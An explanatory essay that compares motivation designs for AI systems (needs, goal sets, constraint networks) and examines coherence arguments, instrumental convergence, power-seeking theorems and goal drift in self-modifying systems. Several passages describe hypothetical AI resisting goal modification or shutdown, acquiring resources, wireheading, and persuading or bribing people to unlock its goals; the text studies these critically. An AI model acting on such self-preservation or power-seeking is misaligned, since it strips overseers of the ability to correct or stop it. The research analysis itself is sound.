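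Loosemore had held a version of this view for a decade. In *On the dangers of AI (Phase 2)* (2005), he imagines a newly built AI whose only motive is curiosity. It studies its own blueprint, sees that its pleasure in learning comes from a module, and wonders what other pleasures it could install. Some motives, such as a passion for making paperclips, might one day lead it to destroy all sentient beings, which compassion would rule out. Loosemore suggests that a machine with no feelings either way would lean slightly towards compassion, because it would understand that sentient beings had produced its own thinking, though he does not regard this outcome as a law of nature.

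Brian Atkins, another member of the mailing list, asked at what point in the program an AI that wanted only paperclips would decide to override that goal. Loosemore answered that under stress he sometimes shouted at his son, and that afterwards he regretted it and would gladly have switched off his anger for good. He wrote that this wish came from "pure self-knowledge" and not from any additional motive. But a father who did not love his son could have the same self-knowledge and no regret. Loosemore's wish seems to come from his love for his son, which was there already, so the example supports Atkins.

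Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, predicts the opposite of what Loosemore predicts. He expects almost all advanced systems to protect their utility functions from modification, though he also discusses exceptions. Such a system judges a proposed change by its present utility function. The nanny expects 90 units of pleasure if it stays as it is, but only 60 if it becomes a swarm system that respects people's objections, because it would then leave them alone. It therefore rejects the redesign. Loosemore dismisses Omohundro's analysis because he thinks it depends on the infallibility doctrine. But the nanny can make this comparison while doubting all its estimates, as long as it has no reason to think that the redesign would produce more pleasure.

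A nanny that knew it was fallible would still have good reasons to change some things. Errors in its probabilities or planning could reduce the pleasure it produces, so it would look for better methods of prediction and add more sanity checks on its conclusions. It might even adopt relaxation for its reasoning if that worked better. Loosemore's prediction is plausible in this respect, but better reasoning would only make the nanny better at delivering dopamine if its goal stayed the same. It would give up that goal only if it already had another goal that this would serve, such as doing what its programmers meant, and in that case it would have abandoned the dopamine drip when they first objected.

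## Whether these systems are, or would become, utility maximisers

Loosemore expected a utility maximiser to rebuild itself as a constraint system, whereas Omohundro expects a sufficiently capable machine of almost any design to turn itself into a utility maximiser. If Omohundro is right, it matters much less whether designers start with needs, several goals or a network of constraints.

The claim that a drive-based agent is "really" a utility maximiser can mean three things. The agent's program may compute a utility function and use it to choose actions. A utility function may describe the agent's behaviour even though the program doesn't compute one. Or the agent may come to act as if it had a utility function, because agents that don't will waste resources or lose them to others. Reading the code can settle the first claim. The value of the second depends on what the description predicts,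 and the third depends on the pressures the agent will face.

### What the designs contain

The household robot's three needs are easy to rewrite as a utility function:

U = −[2 · max(0, 0.6 − battery) + 1 · max(0, 0.8 − map) + 3 · max(0, 0.6 − approval)]

Each term in the brackets is one of the robot's urges. On the morning when the urges were 0.4, 0.1 and 0.3, U was −0.8. U reaches its maximum of 0 when all three needs are at their targets. Needs with fixed weights therefore amount to a utility function with an upper limit, and a robot that always chose the action with the highest expected U would be a utility maximiser.

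The robot as first described acts on its strongest urge, so it can choose differently from a maximiser. Suppose its map is slightly worse, at 0.6, so that the urge to update it is 0.2. If the robot went to the kitchen, it could clear the table and inspect the moved furniture on the way, removing urges of 0.3 and 0.2. Going to the dock would remove only the urge of 0.4. The maximiser goes to the kitchen and the urge-follower goes to the dock, although they have the same needs, targets and weights.

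MicroPsi departs further from maximisation because its selection threshold makes the choice depend on what the agent is already doing. With urges of 0.360 for food and 0.372 for company, and a threshold of 0.1, the agent keeps walking towards whichever it set out for. A function of the need levels alone can't produce both choices, because the levels are the same in each case. A programmer could add the current motive to the function, but the function would then partly score the agent's habit of finishing what it has started. The slow route in Mikeda and Goertzel's architecture is closer to a utility function, since it gives each possible act a weighted score. But the agent blends those scores with preferences from a fast route that leaves out most of the agent's goals.

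In a relaxation network with symmetric links, every flip lowers the energy, so one could call the negative of the energy the network's utility. This differs from a utility function over outcomes in the world, because the energy is a property of the network's state. The robot in the earlier example could therefore settle on a low-energy state that represents clearing the table in silence, even though this is impossible in any real kitchen.

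### When a description predicts something

Any behaviour can be described as maximising some utility function. If a robot spins on the spot until its battery dies, an observer can assign a utility of 1 to doing that and 0 to everything else, which makes the robot a perfect maximiser. The same method makes a stone lying in a field a perfect maximiser too. Because the observer writes the function after seeing the behaviour, it rules nothing out and doesn't help predict what the robot would do with a fresh battery. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, point out a similar circularity in psychology, where animals are said to seek reward and reward is defined as whatever animals seek.

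Calling a system a utility maximiser tells us more once we limit what its utility can depend on. Wentworth and Lorell (2024), in *A simple toy coherence theorem*, show this for an agent that moves between states without chance or uncertainty and values only the final state. Suppose a robot can move between the kitchen, the hall and the study at every step, but always stays where it is. When it starts in the kitchen, it could end in the hall but doesn't, so if it maximises utility, the kitchen must be worth at least as much to it as the hall. The same reasoning applies to every pair of rooms, in both directions. The robot's behaviour therefore fits only a utility function that values all three rooms equally, and under that function any behaviour would be optimal.

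If the function may also reward the robot at every step, the result no longer holds, because the function can simply reward staying put. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that coherence, meaning consistency of this kind, constrains agents that work towards distant outcomes. An incoherent agent can still maximise something, but mainly something short-range. Their proof fails if the agent is unsure which state it is in, as any real robot would be.

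An urge responds to a present shortfall, so an agent that only reacts to its urges can keep its battery charged even if its preferences about next month are thoroughly inconsistent. The further ahead it plans, the more those inconsistencies affect its behaviour. Researchers who fit utility functions to some of a language model's choices similarly need to test whether those functions predict its other choices.

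### Homeostatic reinforcement learning

Keramati and Gutkin escape the circle by defining reward through quantities that a physiologist can measure. They represent an animal's internal state as a point H, with one coordinate for each regulated variable, such as blood glucose or body temperature. The drive is the distance between this point and the ideal state H*:

D(H) = (Σᵢ |hᵢ* − hᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m)

The constants n and m determine how steeply the drive grows. The reward for an outcome is the amount by which it reduces the drive, r = D(before) − D(after), so an outcome that increases the drive is a punishment. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm then learns which actions bring the most reward over time, with later rewards counting for less.

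Suppose the drive starts at D₀ and passes through D₁, D₂ and so on until the animal reaches its ideal state. If each step of delay multiplies a reward by γ, the total reward is

(D₀ − D₁) + γ(D₁ − D₂) + γ²(D₂ − D₃) + … = D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

The animal cannot change D₀, and 1 − γ is positive whenever γ is below 1. The behaviour that collects the most discounted reward is therefore the behaviour that minimises the discounted sum of deviations.

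For example, an animal with a drive of 4 might reduce it to 2 and then to 0. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, it earns 2 + 0.9 × 2 = 3.8. If it first lets the drive grow to 6 and then brings it to 0, it earns −2 + 0.9 × 6 = 3.4. Without discounting, both routes earn 4, and the animal has no reason to prefer the first. Keramati and Gutkin take this as an explanation of why animals discount the future.

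An agent built this way has a utility function, which is the negative of the discounted sum of its drives, so an agent can be both drive-based and a utility maximiser. However, the proof requires rises and falls to count equally, and MicroPsi's separate gain and loss parameters violate that condition. A learner that maximised MicroPsi's pleasure signal would also be a utility maximiser, but its utility would not be highest at the targets. The agent that gains from quarrelling with its friends is an example.

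Maximising reward over time also makes an agent act before it has any urge. In an experiment that Keramati and Gutkin model, rats received a distinctive cue and then an injection of ethanol, which lowers body temperature. The drop in temperature was large on the first day and gradually disappeared over eight days. On the ninth day the experimenters gave the cue without the ethanol, and the rats' temperature rose above normal. They had learned to warm themselves in advance. A simulated agent learned the same response because it reduced the total deviation from normal temperature over the following day. An agent that acted only when it had an urge would not have warmed itself at the cue. This foresight is useful, but it could also lead an agent to stockpile.

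The theory makes testable predictions. If one outcome would reduce an animal's deviation and another would increase it, the animal should take the one that reduces it first, even though the net effect is the same in either order. The theory covers less than MicroPsi, where eight of the twelve needs are social or cognitive. Keramati and Gutkin apply their theory only to rewards with a regulatory system behind them, and they leave social rewards and novelty as an open problem. *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning* (2024) extends the approach with more powerful learning methods but again studies feeding.

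### Why inconsistent preferences cost something

The argument that other designs will turn into maximisers comes from a talk at the first conference on artificial general intelligence in 2008. In *AGI-08 Talk*, Omohundro (2009) said that almost every sufficiently powerful system, "including all the systems we have discussed at this conference", would converge on one architecture, whether it began as a neural network, a theorem prover or a genetic algorithm.

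Omohundro's argument begins with circular preferences. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis will drive round in circles, burning fuel without ever improving their situation by their own standards. Others can profit by charging them for each move, which economists call a money pump. Competitors in markets and in evolution punish such mistakes, but only the ones they have already discovered. A machine that can inspect and rewrite itself would look for every possible vulnerability and remove it where the repair was worth the effort. According to Omohundro, this process ends in an agent that maximises expected utility.

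Omohundro expects such an agent to improve itself, state its goals explicitly, protect them from change, defend itself and acquire resources. He argues that even a chess robot would resist being switched off, because it cannot play chess while it is off. He calls these tendencies "drives" and expects them in advanced systems of any design unless designers explicitly counteract them. The word is confusing here, since these drives are not needs like hunger. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, remarks that nobody would say people have a drive to fill in their tax returns, although doing so helps with most of their other aims. He prefers the term "instrumental convergence", meaning that agents with very different final goals will often pursue the same intermediate ones, because those help with almost any goal. Benson-Tilsen and Soares, in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*,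 describe these arguments as primarily philosophical and offer a mathematical model of them.

A drive-based agent can be money-pumped without having circular preferences at any one moment. Suppose the household robot can book Sunday afternoon either at the dock or with its owner, and each change of booking costs one credit that it could otherwise spend on spare parts. It is initially booked with its owner, and it judges both options by its current urges. Every morning its battery is low, its urge for charge is 0.4 and its urge for approval is 0.3, so it pays a credit to switch to the dock. Every afternoon its battery is full and its urge for approval has grown to 0.6, so it pays another credit to switch back. By Saturday evening it has spent twelve credits and has the booking it started with, although nothing during the week changed how much charge or approval it will need on Sunday.

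The robot's shifting urges would do no harm if it paid for an hour at the dock each morning and an hour with its owner each afternoon, because it would get what it needed both times. It loses credits only because it uses its current urges to value something it will receive on Sunday, much as people buy too much food when they shop hungry. Designers could fix this by having the robot estimate what its urges will be on Sunday and judge the bookings by those. The robot would then use one standard all week, which would bring it a step closer to a utility maximiser, as Omohundro predicts.

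### Whether consistency requires a utility function

The general argument has a gap in it. Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, examined the theorems that writers on AI safety cite and found none stating that an agent must maximise expected utility or else risk a needless loss. The best known is the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem. It states that an agent's choices between gambles fit some utility function exactly when its preferences satisfy four axioms:

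- Completeness: of any two gambles, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
- Independence: if it prefers X to Y, it still prefers X after both are mixed with the same third gamble in the same proportions.
- Continuity: if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, some mixture of X and Z is better than Y and another is worse.

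The theorem is not about losing resources. Other results do involve guaranteed losses, but they concern an agent's beliefs, not its preferences. The complete class theorem covers strategies that do worse than an alternative in some respect and better in none, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive.

Thornley focuses on completeness. A person might have no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. If she were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make her prefer it. If she still has no preference, she has a preferential gap, and no utility function can represent her preferences. MicroPsi's selection threshold produces something very similar. The agent walking towards food ignores company at 0.372 and would still ignore it at 0.422.

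In a money pump, such an agent starts with the egg plus a dollar, swaps them for the album, then swaps the album for the egg alone, and ends up a dollar worse off. But the agent never has to make both swaps. Thornley proposes that it never choose an option worse than one it has already turned down. This policy blocks every pump of this kind. It also never makes the agent act against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which trades are coming, and it can reason backwards from them.

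Under this policy, the household robot could pay one credit to move its Sunday booking to the dock, but it would refuse to pay a second to move the booking back to its owner, since that would leave it two credits short of where it started. It would lose one credit instead of twelve. The policy suits the robot imperfectly, because Thornley's guarantee assumes fixed preferences and the robot would have to override its strongest urge every afternoon. Even so, adding the policy to a drive-based design would be a small change, much smaller than converting the robot into a utility maximiser.

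*There are no coherence theorems* does not show that undominated agents (agents whose strategy no alternative beats in this sense) are sensible in other ways. *Let’s look for coherence theorems* describes a game in which a player may refuse to play or may name any whole number. The player loses if the number matches a hidden one and wins otherwise. Refusing is undominated, since any number might be the hidden one. But refusing never maximises expected utility, because with infinitely many numbers to choose from, some must be so unlikely to match that naming one is a good bet, however terrible the loss. A reader objected that a player is still doing something wrong if they turn down every good bet just because they might lose. The example refutes the claim that every undominated strategy maximises expected utility, but few designers would want an agent that behaves this way.

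#### Committees that may merge

Wentworth (2019), in *Why Subagents?*, suggested a different model for agents with incomplete preferences. In his example, a committee is choosing a pizza topping. One member wants pepperoni, another wants mushrooms, and any change needs both votes. The committee keeps whichever topping it has and never pays for a series of swaps that ends where it began, yet it has no utility function. He showed that a committee of utility maximisers with vetoes can represent any preferences without cycles over finitely many options. He thought people might work this way, with competing wants as the members. A robot whose needs could each veto an action would also be such a committee, but MicroPsi's needs do not form one, because a strong urge outcompetes a weak one.

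Four years later he changed his mind. Wentworth and Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, argue that such a committee can do better by giving up some of its vetoes. Their example has two members, with these utilities:

| Topping | David | John |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |

John vetoes any change from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any change from anchovy to pepperoni. Suppose that half the time they have mushroom and are offered anchovy, and the other half they have anchovy and are offered pepperoni. If they use their vetoes, they keep what they have, and David's utility averages 2 and John's 1.5. If they agree in advance to drop their vetoes, they get anchovy half the time and pepperoni the other half, which raises David's average to 2.5 and John's to 2. The committee then ranks pepperoni above anchovy and anchovy above mushroom,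 as a single utility maximiser would. If the two offers aren't equally likely, the members can drop their vetoes at random with suitable probabilities.

A designer or a training process could make this change to the rules between a robot's needs. Wentworth and Lorell list several weak points in their argument. Members with different beliefs about future offers may find no deal that suits both. Wentworth and Lorell also assume that members think ahead when signing the agreement but ignore the future when trading, which is odd unless somebody else writes the agreement for them. So the argument gives committees a reason to merge when they can make binding agreements and foresee roughly what they will face, but it does not prove that they will merge.

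This leaves a pressure towards consistency, whereas Omohundro saw something closer to a necessity. Grace (2021) defends this weaker claim in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*. The pressure can be slight. Bostrom notes that an agent with inconsistent beliefs loses little if it never meets a clever bookmaker or refuses to bet, and that repairing the beliefs takes effort. For a household robot that trades nothing, the harm from shifting urges is mostly a few wasted trips down the hall, and a selection threshold prevents many of those.

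### Whether a full battery is enough

Drive-based designs seem to have an advantage even if they become utility maximisers, because their utility has an upper limit. A robot designed to keep its battery charge between 0.6 and 0.8 appears to need only one dock, whereas a machine designed to make as many paperclips as possible can always use more metal.

That depends on whether the robot responds to its battery level or to the probability of keeping that level within the band. If it acts only on urges, it does nothing about its battery at 0.7, and a second dock would be useless to it. But suppose it maximises the probability that the battery stays in the band all year. With one dock, that probability is 0.99. Each further independent power supply cuts the remaining risk by nine tenths, so the probability rises to 0.999, then 0.9999. The gains keep shrinking but never reach zero. Bostrom makes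 the same point about a machine that has to produce exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could keep checking the count and acquire more resources for further checks, as long as nothing else would serve its goal better.

Utility penalties can stop this. If each extra power supply carries a penalty of 0.001, the robot buys one, which is worth 0.009, and declines the next, which is worth 0.0009. Other needs impose a penalty of this kind automatically, since the robot is away from its owner while it guards the dock. This works less well when all the needs are at their targets, because the robot then has time to spare and even a gain of 0.0009 is better than none. Designers would do better to subtract utility explicitly for the resources the robot takes.

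Discounting also reduces the incentive to stockpile. If a delay of one hour multiplies a benefit by 0.9, a benefit a hundred hours away counts for about 0.00003 of its value. A robot with this discount rate would have little reason to store a spare battery for next week, but it would also fail to prepare for a power cut that was known to be coming. Bostrom adds that discounting does not halt an expansion in which each step soon recovers the resources it used, since delay reduces the weight of future losses and gains alike.

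Errors in the reward can also raise the ceiling or remove it. Keramati and Gutkin model overeating by adding a fixed bonus T to the reward for each helping of very tasty food. If the drive is the square of the distance from the target, the bonus in effect raises the target by T/2K, where K is the size of a helping. With T = 4 and K = 1, the animal settles two units too high. If the drive is simply the distance, each helping past the target reduces the reward by 1 while the bonus adds 4, so the animal never stops eating. A need therefore limits the damage from a mistaken bonus only if each further helping eventually increases the drive by more than the bonus.

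#### Agents that settle for enough

A satisficer is an agent that accepts any option that is good enough. Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, distinguishes it from a maximiser whose utility has a ceiling. If a satisficer's utility is the number of paperclips and its target is an expected utility of 9, it meets the target once it is 90% sure that it has made ten. It then has no reason to make more or to keep counting the ones it has. Likewise, a robot that accepts a 0.99 chance of keeping its battery in the band would buy no extra power supply.

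Armstrong points out that a satisficer that can modify itself can easily reach its target by turning itself into a maximiser or building one to do the work. A more modest plan that reaches the target is equally acceptable, but the satisficer's goal gives it no reason to prefer that plan, so its choice depends on how it breaks ties. A designer could have it choose the acceptable plan that takes the least effort, but would then have to specify how to measure effort.

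*Aspiration-based non-maximizing AI agent designs* describes agents that try to make the expected value of some quantity equal to a given number, so that overshooting is as much a failure as falling short. For a robot aiming at an expected battery level of 0.7, a plan with an expected level of 0.9 is wrong. This rules out some extreme plans, but many plans can have the same average, including one that leaves the battery at 0.4 half the time and at 1.0 the other half.

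Bounded wants may be useful even when nobody designed them. *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* argues that some of the preferences AI systems acquire by accident will take few resources to satisfy, and that refusing them makes a cooperative situation needlessly adversarial. It recommends that developers consider satisfying these preferences as long as they haven't caught the system behaving dangerously. This could work well for an AI that cares about being satisfied today, but one that wants a guarantee of being satisfied forever would still have something to gain from taking control.

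#### Power without maximisation

Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, give a reason to worry about agents that do not maximise anything. They call a decision-maker retargetable if changing one of its settings can redirect it from one set of outcomes to another. One of their examples has a setting from 1 to 6, and chooses A at 1 and B at the other five. A decision-maker that chooses A at every setting is not retargetable.

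When one set of outcomes is larger than another in a suitable sense, a retargetable decision-maker provably ends up in the larger set under most of its settings. An agent that stays alive or gains resources can usually bring about more outcomes than one that doesn't, so most settings lead it towards survival and resources. In *Pac-Man*, for example, a dead player can do nothing further. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) extends the conclusion to machines trained by reinforcement learning, but only insofar as they optimise the reward they were trained on.

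This result can apply to drive-based agents even if they don't maximise, because changing their targets changes which outcomes they bring about. But it applies only if power makes available outcomes that the settings can select. If designers can adjust only the robot's target for its battery, one dock is enough to reach every level from 0.1 to 1.0, and controlling the city's electricity supply adds no new level. OpenCog's goals of joy and growth throughout the universe are different, because an agent with more power could bring about far more of both.

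"Most settings" also refers to the number of settings, not to how likely they are to be chosen. Designers do not choose targets at random, and one who always sets the number to 1 gets A every time. The result is more worrying when training determines the settings, because nobody chooses them directly.

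## Whether goals stay fixed as a system learns and rewrites itself

An agent keeps learning after its designers set its needs, goals or constraints, and if it can edit its own code, it can change them deliberately. Either process can prevent its goals from staying fixed.

### Drift in motives, drift in concepts, and editing

*Goal Changes in Intelligent Agents* (Herd, Read and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes several ways an agent's goals can change. In motivation drift, the agent comes to want different things, as when a person learns to like mushrooms. In representation drift, it wants the same things but changes the concepts it uses to think about them. For example, someone who decides that cows are pets will start protecting cows, although they value pets no more than before. An agent may also deliberately edit its goals to make them easier to satisfy. Researchers call this wireheading,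 a word from a science-fiction story about people who electrically stimulate their brains' pleasure centres.

The household robot could change in any of these ways, whichever design it has:

| | Needs | Several goals | Weak constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drift in motives | The owner always praises the robot in the kitchen, so it starts going there even when nobody is home | "Keep visitors talking", a subgoal of pleasing people, becomes so important that the robot delays guests who want to leave | An impatient owner strengthens the links that favour haste until they outweigh those that favour care |
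| Drift in concepts | The robot learns to count automatic thank-you messages as approval | The robot extends "people" to include characters on television and tries to please them too | The robot files crying under "household noise", so the links that made it respond to distress no longer act |
| Deliberate editing | The robot sets its battery gauge to "full" | The robot rewrites its definition of novelty so that static qualifies | The robot retrains itself on examples in which nobody ever objects |

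Learning can change a MicroPsi agent's goals but not its needs. For example, a robot that needs approval may learn to seek it in the kitchen. If the kitchen is empty and the robot gets no approval there, the need stays unsatisfied and the robot has a reason to look elsewhere. A fixed need can therefore correct some drift in learned goals, but only while the gauge for that need still measures what the designers intended.

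Herd and colleagues argue that protecting an agent's goals against one kind of change tends to make another kind worse. People's motives drift because whatever predicts a reward becomes rewarding in itself, which is how some come to pursue money or stamps for their own sake. Fixing an agent's goals and stopping value from spreading by association could prevent this drift, but the agent's behaviour would then depend heavily on how it interprets those goals, which can change as it learns. An agent designed to maximise diamonds, which it understands as a certain arrangement of carbon atoms, may misapply that goal once it learns about quarks.

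People cope better with such discoveries because their values have spread across many concepts. A Christian who loses their faith often keeps helping the poor because they have come to value helping independently of that belief. Herd and colleagues interpret Loosemore's proposal in the same way. If many concepts each carry some value, a change in one barely changes the system's values overall.

The averaging argument about design errors also applies to learning, with the same limit. Suppose each lesson shifts the value of 10,000 concepts by 0.01. A hundred lessons move the average by only about 0.001 if the shifts are random and independent, but by 1 if they all point the same way. A constraint-based robot would therefore keep its values through scattered odd experiences, but could lose them over years with one impatient owner.

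Whether an agent wireheads depends on how it evaluates its options. Herd and colleagues imagine an implant that gives permanent ecstasy with no side effects and pauses long enough for its owner to eat. A person who adds up expected pleasure should accept it, but one who judges the resulting life by their present goals should refuse, because they would stop pursuing those goals. Designers could therefore have an agent predict the state of the world after each action and score that state by its current goals. Such predictions take far more computation than learning which situations have brought rewards, so Herd and colleagues suggest that an agent might use what it has learned about rewards to direct its thoughts and use predictions to choose its actions.

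Even this would not stop an agent from fooling itself about the world. An agent that values fluffy bunnies might simulate them instead of looking after real ones, if its concept of a bunny covers both. A robot driven by urges has a similar weakness, because a false battery reading of "full" removes its urge to charge just as charging at the dock does.

### Subgoals that outgrow their source

Motives can also drift through ordinary planning. Pei Wang, who developed the reasoning system NARS, describes this process in *The self-organization of goals*. Designers give a system its original goals, and the system derives others as means to them. A derived goal may later become an end in itself and even work against the goal it came from, which Wang calls "goal alienation". For example, a robot might start cleaning the kitchen to please its owner, then keep the owner out so that the kitchen stays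 clean.

In a conventional program, a subroutine stops when the routine that called it stops. NARS instead processes a derived goal independently of its parent, partly because remembering every such connection would take too much memory and time. A goal that outlasts its parent may also serve other purposes or become useful again. To guard against rash action, NARS first uses a newly derived goal to adjust the "desire-value" of an event, which combines the reasons for and against it, and pursues only events with a high enough value. But the desire-value is based on the system's current goals, including those that have already drifted from their source.

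Wang considers goal alienation inevitable in any truly intelligent system. A system could avoid it by deriving only goals that it can prove consistent with the original ones, but in his view it would then be no more intelligent than a conventional computer. He thinks the same process leads people to enjoy art and games for their own sake. His argument suggests that this consistency cannot be fully guaranteed in an intelligent system, but the system could still recheck its most influential subgoals from time to time. OpenCog's cognitive schematics would suit such checks, because they record which procedure is supposed to achieve which goal. Wang concludes that designers cannot control a system through its original goals alone, since its experience shapes its later goals just as much.

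### From preserving goals to managing their change

Goertzel first asked how a system could keep its goals, and later how fast it should let them change. His *On the Preservation of Goals in Self-Modifying AI Systems* (2008) defined goal drift as a change in an AGI's goals caused by unintended side effects of repeatedly revising its own code. He proposed treating self-modification as the repeated application of a mathematical mapping, and thought it plausible that some goals people care about would survive. He warned that the equations in his note proved nothing.

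A reader objected that defending a goal takes effort away from achieving it, and that keeping a goal is not always the best way to achieve it. For example, a person who wants to fall asleep may do better to stop trying.

Goertzel (2014) next proposed GOLEM, a structure that designers could wrap around many AGI systems. He argued informally that it might preserve a system's initial goals while its intelligence grew radically. Goertzel (2015) responded to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* in a paper of the same name. The paper compared the warnings of Bostrom and Yudkowsky with David Weinbaum and Viktoras Veitas's theory of open-ended intelligence. In this theory, an intelligent system maintains itself as an individual but also grows into something it could not have understood beforehand.

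In *Open-Ended Motivations*, Goertzel explains that OpenCog can represent its own reward function as part of its knowledge and refine it by thinking, whereas a standard reinforcement learner has a fixed one. An observer can often say afterwards what such a system was pursuing, but generally cannot foresee what it will pursue after a transformation. Goertzel adds that an open-ended intelligence would not cover the universe with paperclips, since that would destroy it as an individual. He would class a machine that did so as a rogue physical process, something like an atom bomb. This distinction is a matter of definition and would not make the machine less dangerous.

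By 2024, Goertzel was looking for a compromise. In *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution* (2024), he argues that designers cannot simply lock an advanced system's goals, because its adaptable parts would find ways around the locked parts, or the system would persuade or bribe someone to unlock them. Other AIs could guard the locked goals, but only if their own motives were sound. He proposes instead to give the system a metagoal, a goal about how its other goals may change. Some metagoals aim to keep the top-level goals nearly unchanged (goal stability), while others let them change at a limited pace (moderated goal evolution).

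### What the fixed-point argument establishes

The simplest stability metagoal makes each change in the goals smaller than the one before:

d(G(t+N), G(t)) < c · d(G(t), G(t−N)), with c < 1

G(t) stands for the system's goals at time t, N is the interval between comparisons, and d measures how different two sets of goals are. If c is 0.8 and the first change has size 0.1, the next changes are smaller than 0.08, 0.064 and so on, and all the changes, including the first, add up to at most 0.1 / (1 − 0.8) = 0.5. A system that obeyed this rule perfectly would stay within 0.5 of its original goals forever.

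Goertzel expects the system to obey the metagoal imperfectly, because chance events will keep disturbing its goals. He thinks the changes will shrink to a small, steady level instead of disappearing, but the limit of 0.5 depends on their disappearing. If they level off at 0.01, a thousand of them could move the goals by 10 if they all pointed the same way, or typically by about 0.3 if their directions were random. Goertzel compares the system to a damped oscillator that receives random kicks, but an oscillator also has a spring that pulls it back to the centre, and this metagoal supplies only the damping.

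Goertzel uses the contraction mapping theorem to argue that the system settles down. The theorem applies to contractions, which are rules that shrink the distance between any two points to at most a fixed fraction, below 1, of what it was. Applying a contraction F repeatedly leads from any starting point to the same fixed point, which F leaves unchanged. For example, F(x) = 0.8x + 0.1 leads to 0.5 whether one starts at 0 or at 1. In Goertzel's version, F turns the probabilities of the system's possible states in one period into those for the next, and he argues that the metagoal makes F a contraction on average.

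The metagoal does not have that effect by itself. It compares a system with its own past, while the theorem requires two different systems to become more alike. Two systems that never change their goals, one devoted to medicine and the other to paperclips, would be perfectly stable but would never become more alike. If F were a contraction, both would end up with the same mixture of goals, and at least one would have lost the goals it started with.

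Goertzel calls his treatment semi-formal and only sketches the proofs. The fixed-point theorems are well established, but he has not proved that any AGI system meets their conditions. He lists several ways the contraction argument could fail. The system might put too little effort into the metagoal, or its environment might disturb it faster than it recovers. A rare catastrophe could outweigh years of steady behaviour. The measure d might miss the differences that matter. The system might change in sudden jumps, have several resting states or none, or learn to circumvent the metagoal.

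The list grows when the system can also revise the metagoal and the measure d. Goertzel requires these revisions to shrink at the same rate, as judged by the measure in use at the time. For the analysis, he assumes a fixed outside measure that the system never uses. Without one, a system could gradually adopt a measure under which very different goals count as similar, and then report that it had hardly changed.

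For moderated goal evolution, Goertzel also uses Schauder's theorem, which has weaker requirements. The set of possible states must be compact (limited in a certain sense) and convex (any blend of two possible states is itself possible), and the rule that updates the state must be continuous (small changes in the state have small effects). A fixed point then exists, but the system may never reach it. The rule F(x) = −x on the numbers from −1 to 1 meets all the requirements and has a fixed point at 0, yet a system that starts at 0.5 jumps between 0.5 and −0.5 forever. Goertzel therefore proposes that the system search for a nearly fixed state by simulating modified versions of itself, which would take enormous computing power. The search would also give the system a motive to remain simple enough to understand itself.

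A system at its fixed point might still change its goals, because the fixed point is a set of probabilities. A system that spent half its weeks protecting people and half making paperclips could have the same probabilities every week. Goertzel accepts that the goals may keep evolving, and this metagoal limits the change in each interval to a constant k. With k = 0.01, the goals could still move a distance of 1 over a hundred intervals.

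He expects real systems to combine the two approaches, preferring moderated evolution where it seems feasible and stability where it does not. If survival or growth looks impossible under either approach, the system may set both aside and modify itself more adventurously. The protection against uncontrolled goal change would then lapse when a system believed it would be shut down, which is when people would most want its goals to be predictable.

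### MetaMo's contraction condition

The MetaMo framework, which Lian and Goertzel presented in 2025, turns these ideas into a general model of motivation. Mikeda and Goertzel summarise it in their design for conversational agents. MetaMo describes an agent's motivation as a joint state, X = G × M, which combines its goals G with its modulators M. At each update the agent first appraises what the situation means for that state (Ψ) and then decides what to do (D), so the whole update is F = D ∘ Ψ.

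The agent has two overgoals above its ordinary goals. Individuation favours continuity, caution and a stable identity, while transcendence favours exploration and growth. In CompanionAgent, the meditation coach, individuation keeps the agent in its role and transcendence leads it to deepen its guidance. Mikeda and Goertzel consider this tension desirable, because individuation alone would make an agent rigid and transcendence alone would make it incoherent. Goertzel's *Evolving Deeply Ethical and Joyously Conscious AGI systems via Paraconsistency* adds a tension between accepting things as they are and acting to relieve suffering. He has tried that version only in toy simulations.

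The stability condition applies to any two motivational states x and y:

d(F(x), F(y)) ≤ c · d(x, y) + ε, with c < 1

Here ε is a small allowance. After n updates with the same inputs, two runs that began a distance d₀ apart are separated by at most

cⁿ · d₀ + ε · (1 − cⁿ) / (1 − c)

With c = 0.8 and ε = 0.05, an initial distance of 1 shrinks to at most 0.85 after one update, 0.33 after ten and 0.26 after twenty. Over time, the two runs come within ε / (1 − c) = 0.25 of each other. Very small differences may grow at first, for example from 0.01 to 0.058 after one update, but not past 0.25. Transcendence loosens the update, and if it raised c to 0.95, the limit would rise to 1.

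This guarantees behavioural stability for any system that meets the condition, so one strange remark from a user could not permanently change the agent's course. The project's page, *About MeTTaMo (Motivational framework)*, also lists ethical alignment among the framework's aims, but the condition does not contribute to that. Suppose each update multiplies the weight of legitimacy by 0.8. Any two runs then become steadily more alike, so the condition holds even with ε at 0, but after twenty updates the weight has fallen to about 1% of its original value.

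The same example shows why the condition can work against goal persistence. MetaMo puts the goals inside the state, and a contraction gradually erases the state's starting values. If one agent starts with a weight of 0.9 on caring for the user and another with 0.1, then after enough identical conversations their weights differ by little more than the allowance, so the designers' choice of starting weights hardly matters.

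The inputs determine what replaces those weights. Suppose each update sets the new weight to 0.8 times the old one plus 0.2 times whatever the user encourages. After twenty updates, the user's encouragement accounts for about 99% of the weight. Any persistent user could give the agent new goals, even though the condition would hold.

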